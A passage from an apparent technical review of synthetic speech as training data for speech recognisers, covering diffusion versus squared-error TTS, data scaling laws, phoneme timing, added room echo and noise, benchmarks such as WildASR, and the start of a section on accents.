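This loss is also a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but the noisy input now carries information about which reading to choose. In the two-pitch example, if the noise typically shifts a value by 20 hertz, a noisy value of 180 could have come from 200, one typical shift away, or from 100, four shifts away. If the noise follows a bell curve, 200 is about 1,800 times more likely, so the average of the possible originals is almost exactly 200. Early in the process, when the noise is strong, the best estimate is still near 150. As the noise shrinks, the value moves toward 100 or 200, depending on the random start. Over many runs, about half the outputs end up near 100 and half near 200, as in the human recordings.

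### Squared error against diffusion

In *Beyond Oversmoothing*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2024) tested whether this makes better training data. They used the same TTS design with both losses. One network produced the pitch, energy and duration of each phoneme, and another turned these into a mel spectrogram. The recordings came from LibriHeavy, a large audiobook collection.

The team varied the number of hours of human speech and the number of speakers used to train the TTS system. For each combination, they set aside three groups of recordings: one to train the TTS system, one to train the recogniser and one to test the recogniser. All three had the same speakers in the same proportions but no transcripts in common, so the TTS system always synthesised text it had not been trained on.

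The table gives the WER ratio, which compares the recogniser's word error rate (WER) after training on synthetic speech with its WER after training on human speech. The ranges cover the different numbers of speakers.

| Hours of human speech for TTS training | Speakers | WER ratio, squared error | WER ratio, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25–62 | 3.62–3.92 | 7.44–8.33 |
| 250 | 60–150 | 2.56–2.66 | 2.46–3.09 |
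| 500 | 125–310 | 2.39–2.65 | 2.04–2.29 |
| 1,000 | 250–620 | 2.45–2.55 | 1.53–1.58 |
| 2,500 | 625–1,531 | 2.42–2.59 | 1.46–1.52 |
| 5,000 | 1,531 | 2.42 | 1.50 |

With 100 hours of recordings, the system trained with squared error did far better than the diffusion model. Recognisers trained on the diffusion model's speech had WERs of 71% to 80%, so that speech was nearly useless for training. The diffusion model probably did worse because it has to learn the whole range of readings, while an average is easy to estimate from a few examples. From 500 hours upwards, the diffusion model did better for every number of speakers tested. The squared-error system hardly improved after 250 hours, as one would expect if it averages away the variety in the extra recordings.

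Extra speakers also helped only the diffusion method. At 500 hours, going from 125 to 310 speakers lowered the ratio for diffusion from 2.29 to 2.04 but raised it for squared error from 2.39 to 2.65. At 2,500 hours, the extra speakers lowered the ratio for diffusion by only 0.06.

The best ratio of WER with synthetic speech to WER with human speech was 1.46 (14.2% against 9.7%), from diffusion with 2,500 hours and 1,531 speakers. A run with 5,000 hours and the same number of speakers did no better, though a single run can't show whether more hours had stopped helping.

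Two features of the experiments may have held diffusion back. The networks were the same size and trained for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of data, so they may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from 5,000 hours of data. The experiments also used strong guidance, which pushes each sample to fit the text and speaker more closely and is known to reduce variety in image generation.

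### How much data would close the gap

Minixhofer and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. If D is the number of hours,

WER ratio ≈ A · D^(−α) + B · D^(−γ),

where A and B are constants. The first term describes an early phase in which the TTS system learns the basics and the ratio falls quickly. The second describes a later phase in which the design of the system limits further progress.

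| | α (early phase) | γ (later phase) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.93 | 0.01 |
| Diffusion | 1.86 | 0.06 |

For diffusion, doubling the data cuts the first term to about a quarter, so that term is almost zero by 2,500 hours. But it only multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.06), or about 0.96. From then on, each doubling lowers the ratio by only about 4%, and ten times as much data lowers it by about 13%.

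To bring the ratio from 1.46 at 2,500 hours down to 1, D would have to satisfy

1.46 × (D / 2,500)^(−0.06) = 1,

which gives D = 2,500 × 1.46^(1/0.06). The last factor is about 550, so D is about 1.4 million hours. Minixhofer and colleagues likewise put the requirement at a million hours or more. For squared error, with its exponent of 0.01, the same calculation gives roughly 10⁴² hours, which in practice means never.

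The estimate for diffusion is very rough. An exponent that rounds to 0.06 could be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.065, and this rounding alone gives a range of about 0.8 to 2.4 million hours. Starting from the ratio of 1.50 at 5,000 hours instead gives 4.3 million hours.

The formula also lets the ratio fall below 1 and towards 0, although the team expected it never to go below 1, because synthetic speech should not be better than the human speech it imitates. A more realistic curve would level off at 1 or higher. If it levelled off at 1.4, no amount of data would close the gap, so it is safer to treat the million hours as a minimum. An Edinburgh thesis on the same research, *Quantifying the distributional distance between synthetic and real speech*, supports a limit of this kind. Giving the TTS system explicit control over speaker, prosody and surroundings lowered the WER ratio at first, but the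 improvement then stopped.

It is also unclear whether the million hours are human or synthetic speech. The paper's conclusion refers to synthetic speech, but in the experiments D was the amount of human speech used to train the TTS system. The recogniser trained on human speech had a WER of 9.6% to 10.0% in every condition, which suggests that the amount of audio used to train the recogniser hardly changed. The results only support a claim about human recordings. This matters to developers, who can generate a million hours of synthetic speech with enough computing time but would struggle to collect that much human speech.

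In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Synthetic Speech for Model Training*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) added another term to the law for the mismatch between synthetic and human speech when the TTS system has little training data. They again found that squared error worked better with small amounts of data and diffusion with large amounts. This time they stated explicitly that synthetic speech can approach or match human speech only if the TTS system has been trained on a large enough dataset.

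Qwen3-TTS was trained on more than 5 million hours of speech, but in the experiment by Kumar's team its WER ratio on bank calls was still 3.6. The law describes a different TTS design and audiobooks read by speakers in the TTS system's training data, so this result doesn't refute it. But the result does show that even a huge amount of training data doesn't guarantee a small gap for other kinds of human speech.

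### Timing

Researchers have studied variation in timing more closely than most other kinds, because many TTS systems predict the duration of each phoneme separately and researchers can replace those predictions. Rossenbach, Hilmes and Schlüter (2023), in *On the Relevance of Phoneme Duration Variability of Synthesized Training Data*, trained such a system on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. Its phoneme durations varied too little, and its speech was 8% to 9% shorter than the human recordings, mainly because it rarely produced very long phonemes.

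The loss function probably explains both problems. The system learned durations by minimising the absolute error, |predicted − actual|, which trains it to predict the median instead of the mean. Suppose five speakers hold a vowel for 60, 70, 80, 100 and 240 milliseconds. The mean is 110, but the median is only 80. A system that always predicts 80 makes the vowel too short on average and never produces the 240.

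The team then trained an attention recogniser, the type most sensitive to timing in Hilmes and colleagues' comparison, on several versions of the synthetic speech. In one version, every phoneme lasted as long as it did in the human recording.

| Phoneme durations in the training speech | Total length | WER, clean speakers | WER, harder speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 81.1 hours | 15.3% | 39.4% |
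| Predicted, all 10% longer | 89.2 hours | 15.7% | 39.2% |
| Predicted, with random variation | 82.9 hours | 13.5% | 36.4% |
| Copied from human recordings | 88.3 hours | 11.2% | 33.1% |
| Human speech | – | 8.1% | 20.8% |

Copying the human durations closed 57% of the gap on clean speakers and 34% on harder ones, with the rest of the synthesis unchanged. Measuring the human durations with another method gave nearly the same final WERs.

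Making every phoneme 10% longer corrected the total length but barely changed the WER, so the average speed was not the problem. Varying the durations randomly did help. For each phoneme, a program multiplied the predicted duration by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2 that differed only slightly from the previous phoneme's. The voice therefore sped up and slowed down gradually, as human voices do.

This random variation gave nearly half the benefit of the human durations. The rest may come from putting long and short sounds in the right places, for instance by lengthening the last word before a pause, which random changes can't do.

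Random variation helped less when the recogniser also learned from human speech. The team took 100 hours of human speech and added synthetic speech made from the transcripts of another 360 hours. With a separate language model, adding the synthetic speech lowered the WER on harder speakers from 15.2% to 11.8%, and random variation lowered it further to 11.3%. Human recordings of the extra transcripts gave 8.9%. The original 100 hours presumably already contained much of the variety in timing that the synthetic speech lacked.

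Timing can drift from that of human speech even in a system without a separate duration predictor. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of Tacotron 2, an older TTS system that generates its spectrogram step by step and decides at each step whether to move on to the next sound. Across 777 sentences, its speech averaged 4.36 syllables per second, against 4.22 in human recordings of the same text. The researchers kept only sentences in which the synthetic clip was at least as easy to transcribe as the human one, so skipped words are unlikely to explain the difference. The system was trained to reproduce each recording, and this training did not directly control its overall range of speeds.

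### Random sampling does not guarantee variety

Averaging is not the whole problem, because systems that sample at random don't always produce the best training data. In 2024, Rossenbach and colleagues compared five decoders, including Glow-TTS and Grad-TTS, which both use random sampling. The best training data came instead from a recurrent decoder that builds the spectrogram step by step and is trained to minimize absolute error.

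Several details of the experiment help to explain this. All five systems used the same kind of duration predictor, which gives each phoneme one fixed duration, so sampling could vary the sound but not the timing. They also learned from only 100 hours of speech, and diffusion did badly with that amount in *Beyond Oversmoothing*. Finally, sampling added faults as well as variety. Glow-TTS produced visible noise and blurred the transitions between phonemes, while Grad-TTS sometimes turned very short sentences into a noisy grid.

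The recurrent decoder may also have an advantage because it bases each step on the part of the spectrogram it has already produced, which determines some details that the text doesn't specify. For example, if a sentence starts at a high pitch, the average continuation is also high.

Much larger systems still differ widely in how much their speech varies. For *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) had seven voice-cloning systems read each sentence five times in the same voice, with a different random start each time. They converted the clips into sequences of symbols and counted the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, much as WER is computed from transcripts. Their measure had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings of how different two clips sounded, compared with 0.30 for the usual measure of pitch difference.

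| System | Method | Training data | Variety score on LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGCT | fills in masked symbols | 100,000 hours | 139.8 |
| CosyVoice 2 | step by step, then flow matching | about 167,000 hours | 134.3 |
| XTTS-v2 | step by step | about 27,000 hours | 127.8 |
| ZipVoice | flow matching | 100,000 hours | 114.5 |
| E2 TTS | flow matching | 100,000 hours | 84.9 |
| F5-TTS | flow matching | 100,000 hours | 79.6 |

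Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and also starts from random noise, yet the three systems that relied on it alone varied least. Yang and colleagues think this is because these systems aren't given explicit information about which part of the audio belongs to which part of the text, so the two are only loosely matched and training pulls the network back towards an average. XTTS-v2 varied more than all three with about a quarter of their training data, so the design seems to matter more than the number of hours.

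Timing was important here too. Varying the length of the clips by up to 20% in either direction raised F5-TTS's score by 27% and MaskGCT's by 14%. Some of that increase is automatic, because clips of different lengths need more changes to match. The scores also compare the systems only with one another, so they don't measure how close any system comes to human variety.

### Rewarding clear speech

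Fine-tuning a TTS system to speak more clearly can also make its speech less varied. When Yang's team fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 to favor more intelligible clips, its variety score fell by 19%. The same fine-tuning lowered MaskGCT's score by only 3%.

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, found a stronger effect in a Korean call-centre system. They trained it with reinforcement learning. The system generated several clips of a sentence, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on how easily Whisper could transcribe the clip. Whisper's character error rate on the system's speech fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, the lowest of all the systems tested, but the pitch became almost monotone. In blind comparisons, listeners ranked this version last of nine.

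If a flat, careful reading is the easiest to transcribe, rewarding a system only for correct transcription favors that kind of reading. Fine-tuning on human listeners' choices had the opposite effect. After two rounds of 200 choices each, the fine-tuned version ranked first, with a character error rate of 3.6%.

### What listeners still notice

Baroudi and colleagues report that the listeners who judged the Qwen3-TTS clones described, as well as the missing breaths and background sounds, differences in timing. The human speakers changed speed within a sentence and paused where the punctuation suggested, while the clones mostly kept an even pace. Two listeners also found that emotion sounded weaker in the clones of acted dialogue.

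The average pitch of the clones, by contrast, covered nearly the same range across all clips as that of the real speakers, only a few hertz lower. The remaining differences are mostly in how speech changes from moment to moment, which an average over the whole clip can't capture. That fits the 2022 experiment by Minixhofer and colleagues, in which most of the gap remained after matching the average pitch and loudness of each recording.

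Breaths and background sounds are also part of the one-to-many problem. A transcript doesn't normally mark where a speaker breathed in or someone closed a door, so the TTS system has to add such sounds at random or leave them out.

Copying the voice well did not make up for these differences. Of the systems studied, F5-TTS came closest to the real speakers' voices on the meeting recordings, but listeners mistook its clips for human in only 1% of rounds. With three listeners, the test can't show how much each difference matters. Listeners may have recognized many of the clones from the missing background alone, whatever their prosody.

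### Why natural speech can be poor training data

Listeners who rate one clip at a time don't notice a lack of variety in timing, just as they don't notice that VITS has a single voice. A TTS system could read a thousand sentences at exactly 4.5 syllables per second, a common speaking rate, and get a perfect score on every clip.

A recogniser learns from all its training clips together. If a word always lasts about 300 milliseconds in those clips, the recogniser may fail when a tired speaker stretches it to 600, even if every clip sounded human. Naturalness ratings measure whether each synthetic clip sounds human, but training depends more on whether the clips cover the range of speech that people produce.

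Synthetic speech that is easy to transcribe can also be poor training data, as duration experiments by Rossenbach and colleagues show. When they made every phoneme 20% longer, an existing recogniser transcribed the synthetic speech with a WER of 2.0%, the lowest of any version. But the recogniser they trained on this speech had a WER of 41.1% on the harder human speakers, the highest of any version in that series. When they copied durations from human recordings, the existing recogniser's WER on the synthetic speech was higher, at 3.0%, but training on that speech gave the lowest WER on the harder human speakers, 33.1%.

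## Background noise, rooms and phone lines

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems usually produce speech that sounds as if it was recorded in a quiet studio. Human speech reaches a recogniser through a room, a microphone and often a phone line, which engineers collectively call the channel. The channel adds echo and noise and removes parts of the sound, and clean synthetic training speech includes none of these effects. Developers can imitate them in software. In a 2026 study of bank calls, adding room echo to synthetic training speech made it sound less natural but lowered the recogniser's word error rate (WER).

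### A model of a recording

A simple model treats a recording as speech that has passed through a room, with noise added:

y = (h ∗ s) + n

Here s is the speech as it leaves the mouth, n is the noise, and h is the room impulse response (RIR), a recording of how the room echoes a single click. The microphone and any phone line then alter the combined signal y before a computer stores it.

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution. Each sample of the speech sets off its own copy of the room's echo, and convolution adds up all the copies:

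(h ∗ s)(t) = h(0)·s(t) + h(1)·s(t − 1) + h(2)·s(t − 2) + …

Suppose a room produces a single echo, two samples late and half as strong, so that h is 1, 0, 0.5. If the speech samples are 4, 2, 0, 0, the microphone receives 4, 2, 2, 1. The speaker is silent from the third sample on, but the microphone still receives the echo. A real room produces thousands of overlapping echoes. At 16,000 samples per second, an RIR that lasts half a second has 8,000 values.

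The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

If the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, the logarithm is 2 and the SNR is 20 dB. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. Doubling the noise power lowers the SNR by about 3 dB.

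An SNR also depends on when and where someone measures it. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speech recorded from across a room, measures it after the room has altered both the speech and the noise, because a room can strengthen one more than the other. It also counts only the moments when the person is talking. Including the pauses would give a slow speaker a lower SNR than a fast one, even if every word were just as easy to hear.

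### What the channel does to speech sounds

Echo smears the sounds of speech over hundreds of milliseconds. A T, for example, consists of a brief silence followed by a burst of air. In a room with strong echo, the tail of the previous vowel fills that silence, which makes the T harder to tell from other consonants.

Noise damages weak sounds the most. Vowels carry much more energy than consonants such as F, so noise that barely affects the vowels can hide an F completely.

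Saini and colleagues note that a traditional phone line transmits nothing above 4,000 hertz, while most of the energy in consonants lies between 2,000 and 8,000. S and F differ mostly in the missing frequencies, which is one reason people say "F for Freddie" when they spell a name over the phone. The line's codec, which compresses the audio, then removes some of the remaining detail.

If a sound is too loud for the microphone, the recording equipment cuts off the peaks of the waveform. This is called clipping, and it adds harsh frequencies that the speaker never produced.

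These effects also interact. For instance, a codec must use some of its limited data to encode the noise, which leaves less for the speech. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), a benchmark for phone speech in Amharic, therefore recommends that simulated phone lines combine limited bandwidth, resampling, compression, distortion, noise and short losses of signal.

### WildASR

To find out how much each kind of damage matters, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, created a benchmark called WildASR. They released it in March 2026. They started with human speech, because synthetic speech lacks hesitations and unsteady pronunciation, and then used software to add one distortion at a time. The words and speakers stayed the same, so any increase in errors came from the distortion. The five distortions were:

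- **Echo:** simulated rooms in which sound takes 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds to fade by 60 dB.
- **Distance:** a speaker 4, 8 or 16 metres from the microphone in a simulated room.
- **Phone codecs:** G.711, which landlines and internet calls use, or GSM, from older mobile phones. Both versions have only 8,000 samples per second.
- **Noise gaps:** three or five stretches of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, inserted between fragments of speech.
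- **Clipping:** flattening the highest 40% of the waveform's amplitude values.

The team tested seven systems, including Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, on read sentences and on conversations. The table of English results gives the median WER across the seven systems.

| Distortion | Read speech, average WER | Read speech, median WER | Conversation, average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
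| None | 4.1% | 3.6% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 5.1% | 31.9% |
| Distance | 15.8% | 6.5% | 26.0% |
| Phone, G.711 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 20.5% |
| Phone, GSM | 5.2% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% | 5.5% | 87.6% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 8.5% | 30.6% |

Some of the high averages on read speech are each due to a single system. Nova 2, a commercial recogniser, had a WER of 71.0% on distant speech and 60.4% on clipped speech, while no other system exceeded 13% on either. Qwen2-Audio had a WER of 48.3% on speech passed through the G.711 phone codec, while the other six stayed below 7%. The median better reflects a typical system, and by that measure clipping did the most harm to read English and phone codecs had very little effect.

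Conversations were harder to transcribe than read sentences even without distortion, and noise gaps made them much harder. Clip length may explain much of this. Published clip counts and durations imply that the English conversational clips average only about two seconds, compared with ten seconds for the read sentences. The inserted noise averages 1.2 seconds, so it takes up about a third of a conversational clip but only a tenth of a read one. A short clip also contains few words, so a handful of invented words can push its WER above 100%.

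The effects differed widely between languages. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the team counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. Noise gaps raised the error rate on Chinese conversations from 14.6% to 24.9%, but on Japanese and Korean ones from just under 20% to about 140%. The GSM codec had little effect on English conversations, yet it raised the error rate on Korean ones from 19.5% to 47.6%.

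People could still understand most of the recordings. Independent annotators who transcribed samples from WildASR, which also includes accented speech and children's speech, had an average error rate of 4.7%.

An average error rate can also hide very bad results on individual clips. When the team gradually increased the echo for Qwen2-Audio, the error rate on its worst clips rose faster than the average. A voice assistant with an acceptable average could therefore fail completely for some users in echoing rooms.

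### Newer tests

Few other researchers have results on WildASR, and they can test only part of it. Licences have so far limited the release to seven sets of English recordings, according to the data's download page, Boson AI's *WildASR* (2026). The six sets for noise and channel effects contain only read speech.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, ran two openly available NVIDIA recognisers on the released sets. Phone codecs again raised the WER only slightly, from 7.9% to 9.2% for one recogniser and from 7.1% to 7.4% for the other. With echo, distance or clipping, both had WERs of 13% to 18%. These figures average the WERs of individual clips, whereas Tay and colleagues divided all the errors by all the words, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

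The two NVIDIA models rarely invented fluent text when the audio was damaged, although Tay and colleagues had warned that recognisers often do. Sayed and colleagues selected 301 transcripts that differed strongly from what the speaker had said, and an AI judge classed nine of them as fluent inventions. Neither recogniser contains a large language model, which might fill gaps with plausible sentences.

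Saini and colleagues provide more recent results, though on a different benchmark. They recorded fifteen people reading sentences aloud in an echo-free chamber, then combined the recordings with noise and simulated room impulse responses from 14 furnished rooms. The table gives results for the 15 leading openly available recognisers in September 2026.

| Condition | Average WER | Range |
|---|---|---|
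| Close to the microphone, no echo | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% |
| In a room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% |
| In a room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% |
| In a room, SNR of 6 dB or less | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% |

All 15 recognisers did about equally well on clean speech, but in the noisiest condition the best had half the word error rate (WER) of the worst, which a developer could not have predicted from the clean results. The smallest Whisper models, which were not among the 15, had WERs above 100% in the noisiest condition because they repeated phrases or made up text. When the speaker moved around the room, the average WER rose by a further 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

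Both benchmarks use simulated rooms, so their results depend on how accurate the simulation is. Saini and colleagues checked theirs by measuring 44 RIRs in an office and simulating the same 44. The recognisers' average WER was 29.0% with the measured RIRs and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The averages are close, but they come from a single office, and for some weaker recognisers the two WERs differed by up to 12.7 points.

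WildASR uses a simpler method that treats walls like mirrors and ignores the way sound bends around furniture. Saini and colleagues cite experiments on software that cleans up speech before recognition. Training it with more accurate room simulations lowered the median WER on measured rooms by up to 38% compared with the mirror method.

### Why synthetic speech has no room

*Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that a TTS model became much worse as the share of noisy recordings in its training data grew. The damage was tolerable only when noisy speech made up no more than 0.1% of the data. Echo had a similar effect and made the generated speech less intelligible, so the researchers recommend removing it from recordings before training.

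A TTS system trained this way is pleasant to listen to, but its output lacks the room acoustics and noise that a recogniser has to deal with. Developers can add these afterwards. In RIR augmentation, a program convolves a synthetic clip with an RIR from a collection, so the voice seems to come from the room that the RIR describes. The transcript is still correct because the words do not change. The calculation takes little time, and the program can place the same clip in many different rooms.

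### Adding echo to synthetic bank calls

Labrak and colleagues tested this method in detail in their June 2026 study of bank calls. The researchers work mainly at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, and they collaborated with Uniphore, which sells AI software for call centres. They used Qwen3-TTS to make synthetic copies of 54 hours of human calls.

In their recogniser, the speech network WavLM passes its output to a 28-layer language model.

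The team first looked for the layers in which human and synthetic speech differed most. They used a silhouette score, which measures how clearly two groups of points separate. If a clip's average distance from clips of its own kind is a, and its average distance from clips of the other kind is b, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the clip lies well within its own group, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Human and synthetic clips were easiest to separate in the first half of the language model, up to about layer 14. By the last layer, altering the sound of the synthetic clips did not change how much the two groups overlapped. The early layers probably still represent how a call sounds, while the last ones mostly represent its words.

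### Replacing and adding human speech

The recogniser had a WER of 8.68% when trained only on the full set of human calls. The team then combined all the synthetic calls with different amounts of human speech, with and without RIRs added to the synthetic calls.

| Human calls used | WER with unaltered synthetic calls | WER with echo added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (5.4 hours) | 10.33% | 9.83% |
| 25% (13.6 hours) | 9.74% | 9.20% |
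| 50% | 9.19% | 8.28% |
| 75% | 8.88% | 8.54% |
| 100% | 8.74% | 8.01% |

Without echo, every mixture of human and synthetic calls gave worse results than the human calls alone. With echo, half of the human calls plus the synthetic ones gave a WER of 8.28%, better than all of the human calls alone. A bank could therefore keep half as many recordings of its customers without losing accuracy, at least on these calls. With only a quarter of the human calls, the mixture did worse than all of the human calls alone, even with echo.

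When the team kept all the human calls and varied the amount of unaltered synthetic speech, the WER stayed between 8.56% and 8.88%, with no clear trend. Synthetic speech without echo therefore did little to help a recogniser that already had all the human calls.

### Filters and changes of speed

In a further experiment, the team trained on half human and half synthetic speech and changed the pitch or speed of the synthetic clips instead of applying RIRs. They also tried filters that remove high frequencies (low-pass) or low frequencies (high-pass).

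| Change to the synthetic calls | WER without echo | WER with echo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.38% | 9.06% |
| Pitch | 9.15% | 8.66% |
| Speed | 9.53% | 8.79% |
| High-pass and pitch | 9.14% | 8.58% |
| High-pass and speed | 9.72% | 8.88% |
| Low-pass and pitch | 8.74% | 9.10% |
| Low-pass and speed | 8.68% | 8.82% |

Removing high frequencies helped the most when there was no echo. Combined with a change of speed, it matched the 8.68% WER from training on all the human calls, with only half as much human speech. The filter may have made the synthetic clips more like the human calls, which had already lost some high frequencies on the phone line.

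Echo helped in every row except the two with a low-pass filter. Labrak and colleagues suggest that echo and low-pass filtering change some of the same features. This is plausible because walls and furniture absorb high frequencies more than low ones, so echo also makes speech sound duller.

### Pooling the layers

The team also changed how the recogniser uses its language model. Normally only the last layer's output goes into predicting the transcript. Their alternative, layer-wise pooling, uses a weighted average of all the layers:

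z(t) = w₁(t)·h₁(t) + w₂(t)·h₂(t) + … + w₂₈(t)·h₂₈(t)

Here h₁(t) to h₂₈(t) are the outputs of the layers at position t, and the weights w add up to 1. The model calculates the weights by comparing each layer's output with a single list of numbers learned during training. When training starts, all the weights are equal, at about 0.036 each.

After training with 25% of the human calls, the last layer had a weight of 0.93 to 0.98 at speech positions and about 0.65 at text positions, so the pooled output still came mostly from the last layer.

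With echo, pooling lowered the WER from 9.20% to 8.70% when 25% of the human calls were used, made no difference at 50%, and raised it from 8.01% to 8.23% at 100%. Without echo, pooling lowered the WER at some of the five amounts of human speech and raised it at others, and the average change was close to zero. Pooling may help when human speech is scarce, but these results are too uneven to show that it does.

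### How reliable the bank-call results are

Two of the team's claims don't match their tables. They write that pooling and echo with 25% of the human calls match the result from all of the human calls, but the WER was 8.70% with 25% and 8.68% with all of them, a difference too small to matter in practice. They also attribute the best result, 8.01%, to echo combined with pitch changes and high-pass filtering. In their table, that result belongs to the run with echo and without pooling, and they mention no filter there. The best result they list for a filter is 8.58%.

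A bigger problem is that the team reports only one training run for each condition. Training starts from random values and uses the data in random order, so two runs with the same data give slightly different recognisers. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a seed, and can measure its effect by repeating the training with several seeds.

A study of airport radio illustrates how much this can matter. Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, adapted Whisper Large-v3 to radio messages between pilots and controllers at Daytona Beach International Airport. They had 673 human messages for training, about 41 minutes in all, and added 288 synthetic ones. They processed the same synthetic messages in three ways:

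| Synthetic messages added | WER, one run each |
|---|---|
| None | 26.1% |
| Clean speech | 25.7% |
| Basic radio sound, without strong noise or interference | 29.0% |
| Full range of radio effects, including strong noise | 21.9% |

In these single runs, synthetic speech with realistic radio noise lowered the WER by 4.2 points, and clean synthetic speech hardly helped. Park and Yang then repeated the first and last conditions with five seeds each, using a slightly different training procedure. The average WER was 24.4% with human messages only and 23.6% with the noisy synthetic ones added. The benefit shrank to 0.9 points, and with two of the five seeds the synthetic messages made the recogniser worse.

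They did not repeat the two middle conditions. It is hard to see why a mild radio effect would be worse than none, so some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance.

Fewer word errors also did not make every part of a message more reliable. In the original runs, the recogniser got the aircraft's full callsign right in 79 of 133 messages when trained without synthetic speech and in 76 when trained with it.

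The advantage of 8.01% over 8.68% in the bank calls is smaller than the 0.9 points that remained in the airport study. But the airport recogniser had far less training data and was tested on only 1,828 words, so its results probably varied more from run to run. In the bank-call tables, adding echo also lowered the WER for all five amounts of human speech, by 0.3 to 0.9 points, which would be unlikely by chance alone. Echo therefore probably helped, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

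### Why less natural speech trained better recognisers

Adding echo lowered the synthetic calls' scores on two automatic measures of sound quality. One of these, a measure of naturalness, had rated the unaltered synthetic calls far above the human ones, so the echo brought their score closer to that of the human speech the recogniser would have to transcribe.

People who rate clips prefer a voice that is easy to hear, but a recogniser for phone calls has to learn which sounds to ignore. If the word "account" occurs in training with many different echoes, the clips have only the word in common, so the recogniser learns to rely on features that the echo doesn't obscure. Training on clean clips doesn't require this, because almost any feature of the sound is enough to identify the word.

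Distorting synthetic speech helps only if the distortion resembles what happens to human speech, or at least trains the recogniser to ignore something that varies in human speech. Removing low frequencies from the synthetic calls and changing their speed raised the word error rate from 9.38% to 9.72%.

Greater similarity between synthetic and human speech inside the recogniser does not guarantee a benefit either, as the earlier comparison of pitch and speed showed. The silhouette score covers every difference between the two kinds of speech, including those that do not affect the transcript.

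### Where added echo and noise help less

Adding noise to simulated speech helps some recognisers only slightly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used simulated conversations assembled from clean LibriSpeech recordings. For a recogniser based on Whisper, adding noise lowered the average error rate from 14.0% to 13.7%, and adding echo as well gave no further improvement. The researchers attribute this to Whisper's huge training set, which contains many noisy recordings.

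The same changes helped much more with speaker diarisation, the task of working out who spoke when. Noise and echo together lowered the system's error rate from 26.1% to 22.2%. Noise alone made the system worse on meetings recorded from a distance, where echo is probably the main difficulty.

A simulated room can also contain mistakes. *RealClass* (2025) describes a system that uses a game engine to turn clean speech from public collections into imitation classroom recordings. Echo and background chatter each improved the resulting recogniser. But the chatter's echo came from the game engine and the speech's echo came from a separate RIR, so the two did not sound as if they came from the same room. The researchers attribute one of their weaker results to this mismatch. Their best recogniser trained on simulated classrooms had a WER of 26.2%, compared with 21.1% for one trained on real classroom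 recordings.

Developers can check for such mistakes by testing on real recordings. *Mega-ASR* (2026) presents a recogniser trained on a large collection of speech with simulated acoustic damage, and a test set of 5,000 clips, including 1,500 real recordings from the internet and 16 volunteers. A recogniser that did well on the simulated clips but badly on the real ones would probably have learned patterns specific to the simulator.

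Synthetic speech with added echo also cannot fully replace human speech. Kumar and colleagues got a WER ratio of 3.6 with synthetic bank calls that already had recorded room echo.

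## Accent

A program can add echo or noise to finished audio, but an accent is part of the speech itself, so the text-to-speech (TTS) system has to produce it. Most TTS systems are trained mainly on standard varieties such as American English, so they provide little speech in other accents for training recognisers. In a 2026 study of Indian and Korean English, synthetic accented speech improved recognition more than half as much as human recordings did, although random changes of pronunciation worked nearly as well as realistic ones.

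### What an accent changes

Everyone has an accent, though people usually notice only those that differ from a standard. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (Zhong, Ross and colleagues, 2026) defines an accent as a speaker's or a community's pattern of pronunciation. This pattern includes vowels, consonants, rhythm and intonation (the rise and fall of pitch).

Lertpetchpun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free L2-Accented Speech Generation*, wrote down typical differences in individual sounds as rules. For four words, the rules give roughly these pronunciations:

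| American English | Spanish-accented English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|
| very | "bery" | "wery" |
| three | "sree" | "tree" |
| big | "beek" | "beeg" |
| stones | "estones" | "stones" |

Accents also differ in rhythm. In American English, unstressed syllables are short and their vowels weak. Syllables in Hindi are more even in length, and many Indian speakers carry this rhythm over into English. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues applied American timing to synthetic Indian English, an accent classifier gave the intended accent a probability of 86%. With the TTS system's own timing, the probability rose to 93%. For Spanish-accented English, the timing made almost no difference.

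An accent can also make one word sound like another. If a speaker pronounces "think" as "sink", a recogniser has to identify the word from the rest of the sentence.

### Why synthetic voices favour standard accents

The main reason is the training data. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a labelled version of the English part of Common Voice, about 70% of the recordings have a United States accent and 25% an English one. All other accents make up the remaining 5%. Text doesn't specify an accent, so a TTS system without other instructions will probably use the one it has learned best.

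Choosing a voice labelled with the right accent doesn't always solve the problem. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested ready-made voices from two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. The 250 listeners each heard voices labelled with their own accent, without knowing this, and chose one of five accents for each voice. The table shows how often their choices matched the label.

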